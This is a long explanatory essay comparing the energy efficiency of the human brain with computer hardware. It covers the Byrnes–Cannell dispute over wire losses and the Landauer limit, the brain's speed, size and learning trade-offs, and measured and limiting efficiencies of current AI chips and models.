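Byrnes (2023) explained in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* why a metal wire isn't a row of separate bits. Suppose a wire on a chip is a tenth of a millimetre long and its voltage takes a tenth of a nanosecond to rise. Light could travel the wire's length about 300 times in that period, and electrical signals travel at a good fraction of the speed of light, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Landauer's argument applies when two bits that could have differed must end up the same, but neighbouring parts of this wire never differed. In the prize discussion, Byrnes compared the tile model to treating every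 atom in a memory cell as a separate bit.

Byrnes used the standard account of wires, in which a wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Changing the wire's voltage charges or discharges this capacitor, and the energy lost is proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter.

The voltage on a chip is high because of the transistors at the ends of the wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably despite thermal noise, while a signal on the wire would be well above the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the same voltage for both because it is much simpler. As a result, the wires lose around half a million times more energy than they would at the lower voltage.

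This also explains why Cannell's predictions are correct. With the capacitance that Byrnes assumed, about 10^-13 farads per millimetre, a 500-millivolt signal loses about 11 femtojoules per millimetre. That is at the low end of Cannell's range, although the formula doesn't involve tiles or erased bits. The formula is also better than Cannell's because it correctly predicts that the loss changes with voltage.

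Byrnes described several ways to run wires at lower voltages. Engineers could put a microscopic voltage converter in front of each transistor, or replace transistors with tiny mechanical switches that respond to weaker signals. He thinks at least some of these would work in principle, and a few exist as laboratory demonstrations, but he doubts they will reach commercial chips soon. An IBM team designed a converter made of materials that change shape under a voltage, but seems to have dropped the project. Cannell predicted that any such method would work only by being reversible in some way, and would have the drawbacks that come with reversibility.

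### A cable that breaks the rule

For much of the discussion, the two sides preferred different models. Ege Erdil, another participant, thought Cannell's numbers matched real wires too closely to be a coincidence, though he was suspicious of the tiles. He suggested testing the rule on a long cable and expected it to hold.

A commenter called spxtr, a physicist who works on nanoelectronics, then did the calculation for a coaxial cable, in which a metal sleeve surrounds a central wire. The version below corrects a small error in the received power.

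1. Send a 1-watt signal at 5 billion cycles a second into 100 metres of cable. The cable's rated loss is 10.9 decibels, which means that 8.1 percent of the power gets through. The receiver gets 81 milliwatts, and the cable turns the other 919 into heat.
2. Thermal noise has a power of kT times the bandwidth, the range of frequencies in use. At 370 kelvin and a bandwidth of 5 billion cycles a second, that is 2.6 × 10^-11 watts.
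3. The signal is therefore about 3.2 billion times stronger than the noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that such a channel can carry as the bandwidth times log2(1 + signal/noise). Here it is 5 × 10^9 × 31.6, or 1.6 × 10^11 bits a second.
4. Dividing the heat by the number of bits gives 5.8 × 10^-12 joules per bit over the whole cable, or 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre.

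The result is about 170 times lower than the bottom of Cannell's range. Extra noise makes little difference, and a weaker signal lowers the figure further. In Erdil's calculation with the corrected numbers, an extremely weak signal would lose only about 11 times the Landauer limit per bit over the full 100 metres, although the bits would arrive very slowly.

Cannell replied that real devices connected by such cables use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But spxtr pointed out that those figures include the powered electronics at each end. The theorem also assumes perfect coding and a perfect receiver, so 0.06 femtojoules is a limit for this cable, not a forecast for a real product.

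Cannell had said he would change his mind immediately if someone found an ordinary wire that clearly used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Byrnes proposed sending 40 billion bits a second through a 30-metre network cable, with most of it coiled inside an insulated box, and measuring the heat. Cannell's threshold implies 2.4 watts. Byrnes expected less than 0.05 watts, because he estimated that the whole signal carries no more power than that.

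Nobody in the discussion reported trying it. Cannell looked up product listings instead, and one described a 15-metre cable that carries 40 billion bits a second on half a watt. That is about 0.8 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below his threshold, provided the cable reaches its full speed at that length.

His best answer was that we can't infer much about a wire a few nanometres wide from a thick cable. Signals travel along a long cable as waves, and only the stretch a wave is passing through needs energy. The wires on a chip are much shorter than such a wave, so the circuit has to charge the whole wire for each bit. DaemonicSigil, who had made a similar argument about cables, agreed that it didn't apply to chips.

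The cable therefore disproves a general rule about electrons in metal, but it doesn't show how to build a better chip. Byrnes's argument about voltage applies to chips, but it depends on switches that nobody has yet manufactured at scale. Cannell's figure for wiring describes present technology well and may hold for a long time, but it isn't a law of physics.

Cannell's picture of wires that erase as they go suits axons better than metal wires. A spike travels in steps, with each patch of membrane setting off the next. This repeated boosting keeps noise from building up, which is the advantage Cannell claims for such wires. But the energy each step takes depends on the physics of ion channels and membranes, and a machine built from other materials wouldn't have the same constraint.

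### What became of the claim

Cannell had already narrowed his claim to conventional computing. During the prize discussion, he also said that he had never offered his wire figure as a lower bound for every method of communication, since the original article mentions optical and superconducting links as exceptions. When Yudkowsky asked whether a synapse could be about as efficient as physics allows, Cannell said he wasn't certain, but he believed the brain strikes a reasonably efficient balance between energy, size and speed.

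He left reversible machines out of the comparison because engineers don't know how to build practical ones, and because a machine that never erases anything also never clears away its errors. He cited a mathematical result that noise quickly destroys all the information stored in a certain class of fully reversible systems. This is a real difficulty, but a machine that is only mostly reversible can correct rare errors using little energy.

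Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr each received $150, some of it from Cannell himself. The awards were for new and substantial technical arguments on either side. DaemonicSigil won for the work on erasing bits, spxtr for comments that included the cable calculation, and Erdil for pressing both sides to identify exactly where they disagreed.

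The organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk about it. By the end he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important. He called himself a layman, so his change of mind is weak evidence about the physics. The calculations by Byrnes and spxtr are much better evidence because anyone can check them.

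### How the operation count fixes the answer

One participant in the prize discussion at first agreed with Cannell, then redid the calculation. He concluded that a millionfold gap was plausible under some estimates of how much the brain computes and implausible under others.

An extremely high estimate of the brain's computing can nearly close the gap. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) assume that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second and that each one erases 128 bits, enough for two 64-bit numbers. At the Landauer limit, that would take 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain uses roughly 3 watts for computing and communication, which is only 1.26 times the limit, the same implausible ratio as in the 2026 paper discussed earlier.

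The multiplication is correct, but the number of operations is not believable. Ma and Guo derive that number from an estimate of the brain's storage capacity, which assumes that neurons can use timing differences as small as the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. A millisecond contains about 2 × 10^40 Planck times, so under this assumption the timing of one spike within a millisecond could carry 134 bits. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulations of a thin axon, noise limited the timing of a spike to about 3 bits.

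If we put 10^15 operations a second into the same formula, the brain uses about 8,000 times the limit, and with 10^13 it uses about 800,000 times. Using Ma and Guo's more conservative estimate of the brain's storage raises their ratio from 1.26 to about 1,100.

Ma and Guo treat the closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 watts as a sign that their model is right. But any operation count slightly below the maximum that 3 watts could support would give a ratio just above 1, even if the count had nothing to do with the brain.

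### The gap under each limit

The table below assumes throughout that the brain uses 20 watts and performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^13 operations a second, the three ratios to the Landauer limit are a hundred times larger, and if it performs 10^17, they are a hundred times smaller. The last two rows give Cannell's estimates, and the last row is for a machine that can be smaller than the brain and so have shorter wires.

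| What "limit" means | Least energy per operation | How far above it the brain runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any possible machine, including reversible ones | No fixed minimum | No finite figure |
| Landauer limit, one bit erased per operation | 3 × 10^-21 J | 7 million times |
| Landauer limit, ten bits erased | 3 × 10^-20 J | 700,000 times |
| Landauer limit, 512 bits erased (an ordinary 8-bit multiplier) | 1.5 × 10^-18 J | 13,000 times |
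| The same multiplier, losing 1 eV per erased bit and ignoring wires | 8 × 10^-17 J | 240 times |
| Conventional hardware the size of a brain | 1 to 2 × 10^-15 J | 10 to 20 times |
| Conventional hardware of any size | No exact figure | "A few" orders of magnitude |

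## Are the brain's speed, size and learning also near a limit?

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that the brain is close to a Pareto frontier of energy use, size, speed and learning, though he adds that this doesn't make it perfectly optimised for intelligence.

This wider claim is hard to refute, because any weakness might be necessary for some strength. We can still ask what the brain gains from each weakness, and whether a machine would have to make the same tradeoff.

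### Speed

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Its signals also travel about a million times slower, at about 100 metres a second in the fastest axons, compared with half the speed of light in a chip. The fastest axon signal covers 10 centimetres in a thousandth of a second, and a signal in a wire covers about 15 centimetres in a billionth of a second. A signal can therefore cross a brain in roughly the shortest time between two spikes, and a chip in roughly one clock cycle.

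Cannell thinks neurons are slow because running faster would take more power. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, power rises in proportion to speed. A machine with the brain's design that used 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would need about 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second (1 megahertz) and 10 megawatts at a billion (1 gigahertz). Low voltage doesn't explain why neurons are slow, since *Brain Efficiency* estimates that transistors running at the brain's voltages could still switch a thousand times faster.

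On a fixed power budget, a slower machine can also use more memory. Each synapse both stores a value and computes with it, so the brain can use its whole memory at once. On 10 watts, a machine a million times faster could keep only a millionth as much memory in use. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, so the faster machine could use only 125 megabytes. He calculates that a lifetime of sensory experience, well compressed, also comes to about 10^15 bits, and argues that a learner needs room for its history.

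A machine can simply use 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour. If it thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, for about nine dollars. The energy per thought would stay the same. An animal with a 10-kilowatt brain would have to eat about 200,000 kilocalories a day, so such a brain could not have evolved.

Cannell's conclusion allows for this. He says a superintelligence on ordinary hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. Both could still think thousands of times faster than a person.

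The brain may also be slow because bodies are slow. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) discusses brain rhythms, the regular waves of activity that help neurons keep time. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume during evolution, yet their rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, perhaps because a few thick, fast axons made up for the longer distances. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles helped set this pace. Muscle proteins are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time. If he is right, part of the brain's slowness isn't due to the physics of computing, and a machine without muscles needn't share it.

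### Size and heat

Cannell estimates that the brain is further from the limit on size than from the limit on energy. He thinks it is probably about 10 times wider than its parts require, which makes its volume a thousand times larger, and at most 100 times wider.

He attributes the extra size partly to cooling. A brain produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface. Doubling its width multiplies the volume by eight but the surface by four, so each square centimetre has to shed twice as much heat. Shrinking a brain without reducing its power causes a similar problem, because a brain a tenth as wide has a hundredth of the surface. Cannell calculates that such a brain would reach about 1,180 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium.

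That calculation assumes the brain can lose heat only by radiating it. Real brains lose heat to the blood, which carries it to the skin, and computers use fans or pumped liquid. Cannell also gives the brain a surface of 0.01 square metres, although a sphere of the same volume has about 0.06. Even with his smaller surface, the shrunken brain would shed 10 watts per square centimetre, compared with his figure of close to 100 for a modern graphics processor. Cooling may well explain why evolution didn't make our heads smaller, but engineers already deal with more concentrated heat.

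Growing larger has other drawbacks. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and signals can take longer to cross a larger brain, according to Scientific American. A signal takes over 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, which spreads them apart and lengthens the axons between them. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but if the bundle of axons joining the brain's two halves thickened enough to prevent any delay, it would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

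Primates partly avoided this problem because most of their cortical neurons stay small. Across primate species, doubling brain mass roughly doubles the number of neurons, while across rodent species it adds only 60 percent. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Parrots and crows pack their neurons even more densely than primates do, so the primate brain isn't as compact as living tissue allows. We don't know whether such dense packing would work in a human-sized brain, where many axons have to be long and thick.

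Signal delay is a much smaller problem for a machine than for a brain. At 1 megahertz, a thousand times faster than a brain, a signal in a wire can travel about 150 metres per cycle. The machine could fill a room, which would make it easy to cool, although its longer wires would use more energy. Cooling and signal delay conflict much more at 1 gigahertz, because the machine would need 10 megawatts and have to be large to stay cool, but a signal would travel only 15 centimetres per cycle.

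### How many steps a thought takes

People can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. Cannell estimates that one neural step, in which a group of neurons gathers a few spikes and passes on the result, takes about 10 milliseconds. Recognition can therefore take only about ten steps in a row, and a one-second judgement about a hundred. He concludes that the brain's circuits use nearly the smallest possible number of successive steps.

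Cannell's best evidence comes from vision. The first layers of artificial networks trained on natural images usually learn to detect much the same simple features as the first visual area of the cortex. He argues that this success should extend to other tasks because the cortex is a general learning system. A region that normally handles vision can learn to process sound if it receives signals from the ears instead.

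This is a good argument about vision but a weaker one about reasoning. A proof or a long calculation may take a person thousands of steps, each depending on the one before. That people recognise a face in ten steps is little evidence that they complete a proof in as few steps as possible. Arithmetic is a useful test because children practise it for years. If the cortex became nearly optimal at whatever it learned, adults would multiply large numbers quickly, but most have to write out the steps. Cannell's claim covers only tasks that mattered in evolution, so it excludes arithmetic.

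Yudkowsky sees the brain's small number of sequential steps per second as a handicap. A fast chip can imitate many slow processors by doing their work in turn, but adding slow processors doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the previous result. He therefore expects that a designer who can use a billion sequential steps a second, instead of a hundred, could build a mind that needs fewer operations in total.

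Cannell replied that a processor doing one thing at a time would waste nearly all of its roughly 100 billion transistors, and that today's leading AI systems do most of their work in parallel. A purely serial machine would therefore be a poor design. But a chip can work in parallel and still follow long chains of steps, so the advantage Yudkowsky described remains for any task that needs such chains. Neither man has shown how large that advantage is.

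### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how much information human behaviour carries in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The estimate excludes details that don't change the text, such as how hard the typist hits each key.

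Slow fingers aren't the main reason for the low figure. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. Specifying one of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits a second, and professional play in the video game StarCraft at 10. The highest rates that Zheng and Meister list are between 28 and 50 bits a second, for reading, speaking and recognising objects.

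The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times as much as the typist uses. *Vision* (2025) gives a similarly low figure of about 40 bits a second for the visual information we recognise, and attributes the bottleneck to the energy that neural computation needs. Zheng and Meister consider it unexplained.

The estimate covers only part of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals used for standing and walking would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang points out that the estimate is based on visible behaviour, so the brain might contain a faster stream of plans that are never acted on.

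The figure also doesn't measure how much the brain computes. A chess program may examine millions of positions before choosing one of 30 possible moves, a choice that carries only about 5 bits. A brain could likewise perform 10^15 operations each second while producing only 10 bits of behaviour.

The estimate does highlight that people follow one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining hundreds at once would give them a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this restriction dates from the first brains, which steered animals towards food. An animal in one place needs to make only one decision about where to go next, and abstract thought may have inherited this restriction. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to bypass the speed limit on conscious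 thought, but he doesn't know why the limit exists. A machine built differently may not have it.

Zheng and Meister's figures also cast doubt on Cannell's explanation of what the brain gains from being slow. A person who absorbed 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times as much. Unless people absorb far more than their behaviour reveals, either they have little use for that capacity or the brain uses it very inefficiently.

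### Learning from little data

The brain's greatest advantage over machines is how little data it needs to learn. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, report that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, whereas large language models usually train on trillions. Even one trillion words is 20,000 times what the child has heard. Frank (2023) estimated that the models train on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child receives.

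Cannell's figure of 10 billion words in a lifetime understates how efficiently people learn, because it is based on five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. At the child's rate of about 10 million words a year, a person would hear about 640 million words in that time, plus whatever they read.

Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has challenged researchers to train language models on only 10 million or 100 million words. The researchers test grammar mainly with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is correct. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. In the work that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent,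 and their pooled answers score 96 percent.

The models do much worse on rarer constructions that children master. One model trained on 10 million words averaged 65 percent on a test of these constructions and barely beat chance on forming questions. Most of the models also went through their training text three to ten times. Training on speech to children gave no consistent advantage over training on Wikipedia, which suggests that children and language models learn quite differently.

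Researchers can replace some of the missing data with extra computation. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) built networks that pass each word through the same layers 16 or 24 times. This adds computation without adding stored values that the network could use to memorise its text. The networks slightly outperformed standard ones at both data sizes. In one comparison on about 10 million words, the average score rose from 45.1 to 46.2.

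Training several models separately and combining them into an ensemble reduces the data needed further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used ensembles, larger models and stronger measures against memorisation, and estimated that with unlimited computing these methods would need about a fifth of the usual data. In qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and 100 million of them make about 77 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of eight. Even if the tenfold saving carries over to much larger models, they would still need 100 to 10,000 times as much data as a person.

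Word counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because children learn from more than words. Frank notes that what children see and hear helps give words their meaning. Gert Westermann stresses in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children take an active part in their learning. Children also inherit a brain shaped by evolution, while a model usually starts from random values.

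People can also replay old experiences in memory, and BabyLM's organisers used this to justify letting models reread their text. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objected that people largely stop attending to anything new while replaying a memory. If so, replay would replace fresh data instead of adding to it.

The gap may be smaller for pictures. Cannell reports that by 2021 the best programs could match trained people at labelling images after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each category, though the programs went through the examples several times. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, trained on far more games than any human expert, as Cannell accepts in a later article. He had earlier claimed that it reached champion level after 40,000 games, about as many as a professional plays in ten years. But the training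 he describes, 100,000 updates on 4,000 positions each, comes to 400 million positions, or 4 million games at his own rate of 100 positions a game.

People therefore remain much better than machines at learning language from little text. But the machines may be poor learners, so this doesn't show that people are near a limit. Cannell argues that brains and deep learning both belong to the most efficient broad class of learners, because their errors fall as a power of the computation used in training. But two learners in that class can differ a thousandfold in how much data they need, as children and language models do.

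### Differences between people

Human brains are all made of the same materials and use similar amounts of power and space, yet people differ greatly in what they can do. Some mathematicians prove theorems that most people couldn't follow after years of study. The typical brain is therefore unlikely to be at the limit of the mathematical ability that its materials, power and size allow, unless exceptional ability has some hidden drawback.

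We can't tell from this how much better a brain could be. IQ scores only rank people, so we can't say how many times more able a genius is than an average person. The causes are also uncertain. The study linking working memory to quick communication between brain regions had only 29 participants.

Yudkowsky expects the design of general intelligence to be far from the best possible because evolution has had relatively little time to improve it. The enzyme that makes ATP is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100 percent efficient, but neurons are much younger, and general intelligence is younger still. Cannell answers that neural networks have been evolving for half a billion years, and that AI researchers have arrived at similar designs.

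That is a reasonable defence of the circuits animals use to see, move and learn. But writing and formal mathematics are only a few thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have redesigned the brain around them. Cannell's claim excludes the methods people use to discover new physics or design algorithms, because he thinks culture and technology are still improving them rapidly.

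## How close are computers to the brain, and to the same limits?

The best AI chips of 2026 are rated at a little over 10^13 operations per joule. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 per joule, about four times as many. But chips rarely run at their rated speed, and the figure for the brain could be a hundred times too high or too low.

### Rated efficiency

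A chip's FLOP/J depends heavily on its precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, so a chip can do more low-precision operations with the same energy.

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its newest graphics processors, called Rubin. The site can perform 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second at 4-bit precision, and dividing by 100 million watts gives 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J. The table repeats this calculation for other precisions and machines. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* gives the power figure for an eight-processor computer, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, written before the launch, gives the one for a single Rubin processor. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 750 watts for that chip, while heise's *Microsoft Azure* estimates 880 watts, which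 would lower the chip's efficiency by 15 percent. The power figures for the Google and Amazon chips are also heise's estimates.

| Machine | Power counted | 4-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | 16-bit FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, whole site | 100 MW | 1.4 × 10^13 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, eight-processor computer | 24 kW | 1.2 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^12 | – |
| Rubin, one processor | about 1.8 kW | 1.9 × 10^13 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
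| Microsoft Maia 200 | 750 W | 1.3 × 10^13 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 |
| Google TPU v7 | about 1 kW | – | 4.6 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| Amazon Trainium 3 | about 700 W | 3.6 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^12 |

The Rubin figures are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies every number. NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10^21 operations a second for running finished models, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip numbers that are zero.

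Measured synapses average about five bits, so the 4-bit and 8-bit columns make the fairest comparison. The brain leads the Rubin site by a factor of 3.6 at 4 bits and 7 at 8 bits.

However, if the brain performs only 10^13 operations a second, the site is 28 times more efficient than the brain at 4-bit precision, while at 10^17 the brain is about 360 times more efficient than the site. Both values lie within the best-supported range, so we can't tell from rated arithmetic which is more efficient.

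The gap would be far larger if computers had to simulate the brain's biology in detail, because chips simulate cells inefficiently. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* cites an estimate, based on a project to simulate a mouse brain, that simulating a human brain this way would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

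### What chips deliver in practice

Chips fall short of their ratings mainly because they can't read memory fast enough. To produce each token, a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, and it performs only about two FLOPs with each weight. A Rubin processor can read 19.2 trillion bytes a second, or 38 trillion 4-bit weights. If it served one user at a time, it would perform about 7.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.2 percent of its rating.

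Operators avoid most of this waste by processing many requests together, so that each weight is read once for all of them. By the same calculation, a Rubin processor would need about 450 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Each request also needs memory for its own text, which limits how many can run at once.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, assumed that chips running leading language models reach 40 percent of their rated arithmetic speed, in line with published measurements of 34 to 48 percent. At 40 percent, the Rubin site's 4-bit figure falls to 5.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, and the brain's lead in energy efficiency grows to a factor of nine. The brain's figure of 10^15 is not discounted in the same way because it counts only spikes that arrive.

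Chips also need other equipment to run. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy behind text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The AI chips used 58 percent of it, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 25 percent, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 10 percent, and cooling and power conversion 8 percent. An efficiency figure for the chip alone therefore leaves out about two-fifths of the energy.

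The brain needs support too, and keeping a whole person going takes around 100 watts.

Some benchmarks make AI look less efficient than it is. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that benchmarks that don't use standard techniques, such as processing requests together, overestimate the energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20.

### Energy for the same work

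We can avoid counting the brain's operations by comparing how much energy people and machines use for the same task. The table shows how long a 20-watt brain could run on the energy used by each of several AI tasks. The figures for a short answer, a reasoning answer and a coding task come from *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates.

| AI task | Energy | Brain time at 20 W |
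|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, measured | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Average request, modelled | 0.80 Wh | 2.4 minutes |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
| Hard problem, modelled | 5.5 Wh | 16 minutes |
| Professional task by GLM 5.2, measured | 119 Wh | 6 hours |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |

Few people could write a useful answer to a question in 43 seconds, so a chatbot often uses less energy than the brain of a person doing the same job. *More than MACs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing energy per word. A person speaking 200 words a minute uses about 6 joules of brain energy per word, and language models on recent NVIDIA chips used less. The measurements for the models covered only the graphics processors, and by Google's breakdown the full system would use about 70 percent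 more. But most people produce words fastest by speaking, and writing a considered answer takes much longer.

The typical request is a poor guide to total energy use. In Garland and Heneghan's model, the average request uses 2.7 times as much energy as the median one, and the most demanding tenth of requests use 58 percent of the energy. Bahi's figure for reasoning answers is also uncertain, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

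The best evidence on longer work comes from *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026). They gave five AI models 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts and planning factory schedules, and measured the energy each model used from start to finish. An AI judge compared each result with the work of an expert who hadn't used AI. If the model's work was at least as good, they credited the model with the time the expert took minus the time it took. If the work was worse, they gave no credit but still counted the energy.

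GLM 5.2, the most capable of the five, used 0.43 million joules per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours, or 3.8 hours per million joules. A 20-watt brain runs for 13.9 hours on a million joules, so it was 3.6 times as efficient as GLM 5.2. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, saved 2.8 times as much time per joule as GLM 5.2, which brings it close to the brain's efficiency.

The result reverses when we count the energy used by the person's whole body and laptop. Together, a 100-watt body and a 30-watt laptop can run for 2.1 hours on a million joules, and both models did better than that.

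These results have some weaknesses. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, and the energy measurements covered the computers but not their cooling. The time GLM 5.2 saved per joule also fell by 65 percent when it was compared with experts who had used AI themselves.

Comparisons like this need to account for failed attempts. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), one model finished every task but succeeded at only 76 percent of them. Dividing its energy use by the number of finished tasks understated the energy per success by about a quarter.

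People who run AI systems often choose speed over energy efficiency. In one of Zeinali and colleagues' tests, eight processors finished only 22 percent sooner than one but used 3.2 times the energy. This can make sense when electricity is a small part of the total cost. In 2023, an NVIDIA H100 processor cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000.

Software can change all these comparisons quickly. Google reports that the energy for its median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, far more than better chips alone could have achieved.

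### The energy of an education

At a constant 20 watts, a human brain would use about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 30 years. Training a leading AI model takes far more energy.

NVIDIA gives the example of a model with 10 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens. Such models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one used 500 billion, training would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, at the usual six FLOPs per weight per token. A Rubin site working at 40 percent of its 8-bit rating would use about 30 million kilowatt-hours for this training, about the energy 5,700 brains use in 30 years.

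However, once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as there are computers for, whereas every person has to learn separately. If the copies did the work of more than 5,700 people, training the model would take less energy per worker than raising and educating a brain. The comparison also leaves out the failed and experimental runs before a successful model, and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind the brain.

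### Where a chip's energy goes

Most of a chip's energy goes to moving information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) compiles typical energy figures for different steps, in femtojoules (fJ).

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 fJ |
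| Reading a bit from main memory | about 5,000 fJ |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 fJ |

Reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as more than 500 arithmetic operations. Even at its full rated speed, the H100 uses about 700 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, and the arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of that energy.

Wires use a growing share of a chip's energy because they haven't improved as much as transistors. A smaller transistor holds less charge and takes less energy to switch. But a millimetre of wire holds about the same charge however thin it is, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire. Transistors also leak a little current when switched off. In the early 2000s, engineers worried that leakage would come to dominate energy use, but a new transistor shape greatly reduced it.

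### How far today's transistors can go

Nearly all of today's computer chips use CMOS, a technology that pairs transistors so that one switches off when the other switches on. Ho and colleagues asked how many operations per joule CMOS could ever achieve. Erdil, a coauthor, also took part in the argument over Cannell's estimates for wires.

They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

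energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of wire for each transistor, and V is the voltage. The calculation uses a wide range of assumed values for each quantity.

- **Q: 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules.** This is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, to allow for reliability.
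- **N: 30 to 3,000.** A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. Perhaps only a tenth of them switch in a given operation, but a real chip also needs control circuits.
- **C: 20 to 200 trillionths of a farad per metre.** The upper figure is today's, which has hardly changed in over a decade.
- **L: 12.5 to 190 nanometres.** Today's chips use about 240.
- **V: 0.1 to 0.6 volts.** Today's chips use about 0.7.

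They then drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. Since a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of its precision, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, leaving room for about a 200-fold improvement.

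Ho and colleagues' result implies about 0.9 femtojoules per operation at 8-bit precision, close to Cannell's minimum of about 1 femtojoule for an 8-bit synaptic operation. They used a very different method, based on the design of real multipliers and wires, so the agreement gives some support to Cannell's figure as an estimate for conventional hardware.

However, the model counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory. At 4-bit precision, its limit is about 0.2 femtojoules per operation, while reading a single bit from today's main memory takes over 20,000 times as much energy. A chip could approach the limit only if memory also improved enormously, or if the chip used each number tens of thousands of times after fetching it.

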